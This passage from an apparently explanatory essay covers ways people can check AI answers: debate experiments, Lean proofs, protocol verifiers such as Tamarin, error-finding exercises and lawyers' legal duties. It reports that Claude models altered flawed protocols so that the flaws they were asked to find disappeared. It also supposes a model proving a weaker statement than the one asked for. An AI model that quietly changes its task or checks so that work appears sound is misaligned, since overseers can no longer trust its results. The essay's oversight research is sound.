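The translator's text is a post-hoc explanation. If Fok and Weld are right, this does not matter as long as the reader can check each step. A reader can do this in school arithmetic, but even a clearer account of how clarithromycin affects simvastatin would depend on a fact about an enzyme that the trainee would still have to look up.

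### Debate between models

A reader who cannot find the flaw in an argument might recognise it when someone else points it out. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories they could not see. Two copies of a model with access to the story argued for different answers. People chose the right answer 88% of the time with these debates, compared with 78% when they questioned a single model that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and 60% without help.

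The researchers also found that AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a single adviser was more persuasive. The single-adviser arrangement, which is closer to using an ordinary chatbot, can induce automation bias, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). But the researchers instructed these advisers to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary chatbot does not do.

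The debates also used a tool that marked which quotations really came from the story, so people could rely on some of the evidence without trusting either debater. This check, which most arguments lack, may explain much of the debates' success, because debates on other kinds of questions have helped less. In Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

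In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, debate scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

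The comparison is less convincing because the debate group started about ten points lower. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so few that the final gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be due to chance. Combining several people's votes after a debate raised accuracy to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not raise accuracy further.

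Other models did far better than these people when asked the same kind of question without a debate. GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 92.9%, so someone who believed either model would have beaten the people who judged a debate. Each debater has to defend the side it is given, which hides the answer the model would have chosen. This makes sense when one has no reason to trust the model's own choice, the situation debate was designed for. But a trainee with a routine question and an accurate chatbot is better off seeing the chatbot's own answer.

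Using another AI as the judge gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which debate outperformed the other methods of supervising a stronger AI, but every method worked less well as the gap in ability grew.

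### Proofs and protocols that software checks

In mathematics and cryptography, software can sometimes check a model's proof. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions and earlier results. The reader does not have to follow the proof or trust the model that wrote it, but she still has to understand the formal statement it proves, because that statement may differ from the claim she had in mind.

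Suppose a developer asks a model to prove that G(x) = x‖x, the generator that writes its seed twice, is secure. The model could state in Lean that each half of the output is random and prove it. The statement is true, and Lean would accept the proof. But security concerns the whole output, so only someone who knows the definition of security would notice that the model had proved the wrong thing.

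Protocol verifiers such as Tamarin and ProVerif do a similar job for sequences of messages. The user writes a formal description of the protocol and the property it should have, and the tool searches for an attack. It normally assumes that nobody can break the encryption itself. *CryptoFormalEval* (Curaba, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that any attack Tamarin finds is genuine under its assumptions, provided the description is correct. The search may never end, because no procedure can determine for every protocol whether an attack exists.

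The tool's result for the Needham-Schroeder protocol depends on whom the description includes. The tool can prove the protocol secure if Alice talks only to honest users, but it can find Lowe's attack if she can also start a conversation with Mallory, a dishonest insider. A developer who has not thought of dishonest insiders may well leave them out. She will then receive a correct proof, but one that assumes safer conditions than her product will face.

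Even people who know cryptographic verification tools well have trouble checking that their descriptions match the real protocol. Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 16 experienced users in *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools*, and 13 of them rated their expertise as advanced or deep. When asked what most limited their confidence in their descriptions, half named the lack of a systematic way to validate them against the real protocol. Seven had no way to compare them with the actual software.

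The tools often gave users little help. Half of the users reported that the tools show no sign of progress during a slow or endless search, and nine complained that error messages do not suggest how to fix the problem. Seven reported that the tools silently ignore some errors in meaning. Of the 12 who used Tamarin, eight often or almost always had to write intermediate statements by hand to guide the proof. The sample is small and the people chose to take part, but beginners would presumably find these tasks even harder. The tools are worth the effort for important protocols. Cryptographers used Tamarin to analyse the encryption in Apple's iMessage, and it helped uncover a flaw in a draft of TLS 1.3, which protects web connections.

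A language model could write the formal description for the developer. Curaba and colleagues tried this with 2024 models on newly invented, flawed protocols. OpenAI's o1-preview handled the theory but often failed to express it in Tamarin's language. Current models are surely much better at that. Claude models tended to change the protocol in ways that removed the flaw they were supposed to find. A proof about the repaired version would not show whether the protocol in the developer's product is secure.

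The developer therefore still has to judge a description that a model wrote, but it is shorter than a full security argument, and she can test it. If she deliberately removes a protection from the protocol, the tool should find an attack. If it finds none, something is wrong with the description. Passing this test does not guarantee that the description is right, but a beginner who cannot check the whole argument can still run the test.

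### Teaching people to find errors

Teachers can use a model's wrong explanations as exercises. In *The Ghost in the Theorem*, an instructor describes putting model-written proofs into the homework for a PhD course in machine learning. If a proof was correct, students got full credit for reading it. If it was wrong, they had to find the exact point where the reasoning failed. Some proofs introduced an equation or symbol without explanation, or skipped a crucial step.

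The instructor judged the exercise a success but gives no figures and had no comparison group. The students also knew that some of the proofs might be wrong and that their marks depended on finding out. A professional with a queue of customers has no such warning and no time to check. The exercise is still attractive because it teaches the subject along with the habit of checking. By contrast, the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training in AI and still became less accurate when the advice was wrong. Pharmacy schools could set a similar exercise using explanations of drug interactions.

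Junior professionals may not be the best people to design their own safeguards. In *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI*, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 78 junior consultants who had recently used GPT-4 in the Boston Consulting Group experiment. When asked how to deal with the risks that might worry their managers, the juniors often suggested measures that experts would not recommend. Kellogg and colleagues say this is because the juniors did not understand the technology deeply, focused on changing people's routines instead of the system's design, and looked for solutions within a single project instead of across the company or the industry.

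The interviews took place in 2023, when almost nobody had long experience with these models, and the study did not test whether the experts' measures worked better. The criticism of routines is only partly fair, because looking up a rule is also a routine, and it would have exposed the invented text in *Cork v Smith* within minutes. A junior who relies on her own vigilance depends on an ability she has not yet acquired. An employer can add a check that does not require that ability, such as software that compares every quoted rule with the official text before a letter goes out.

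### Professional and legal duties

Courts and professional bodies mostly leave lawyers free to use AI but hold them responsible for the result. In *Ayinde*, decided in June 2025, the High Court in London ruled that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The court compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. It added that guidance alone is not enough, and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical measures. In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the American Bar Association makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, and expects managers to set clear policies and train their staff. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry.

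These duties address the easier part of the problem, where someone can check an answer by opening an authoritative source. They help less with a plausible argument about what a real rule means. No one has isolated their effect on how often lawyers accept wrong answers, and better models may explain much of the fall in court cases during 2026.

The European Union's AI Act deals with overreliance more directly. As passed in 2024, it required companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with one that governments and the Commission itself encourage AI literacy.

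The Act also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency and can disregard or override the output. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and certain medical devices. It would not normally include a general chatbot that explains an encryption protocol to a developer.
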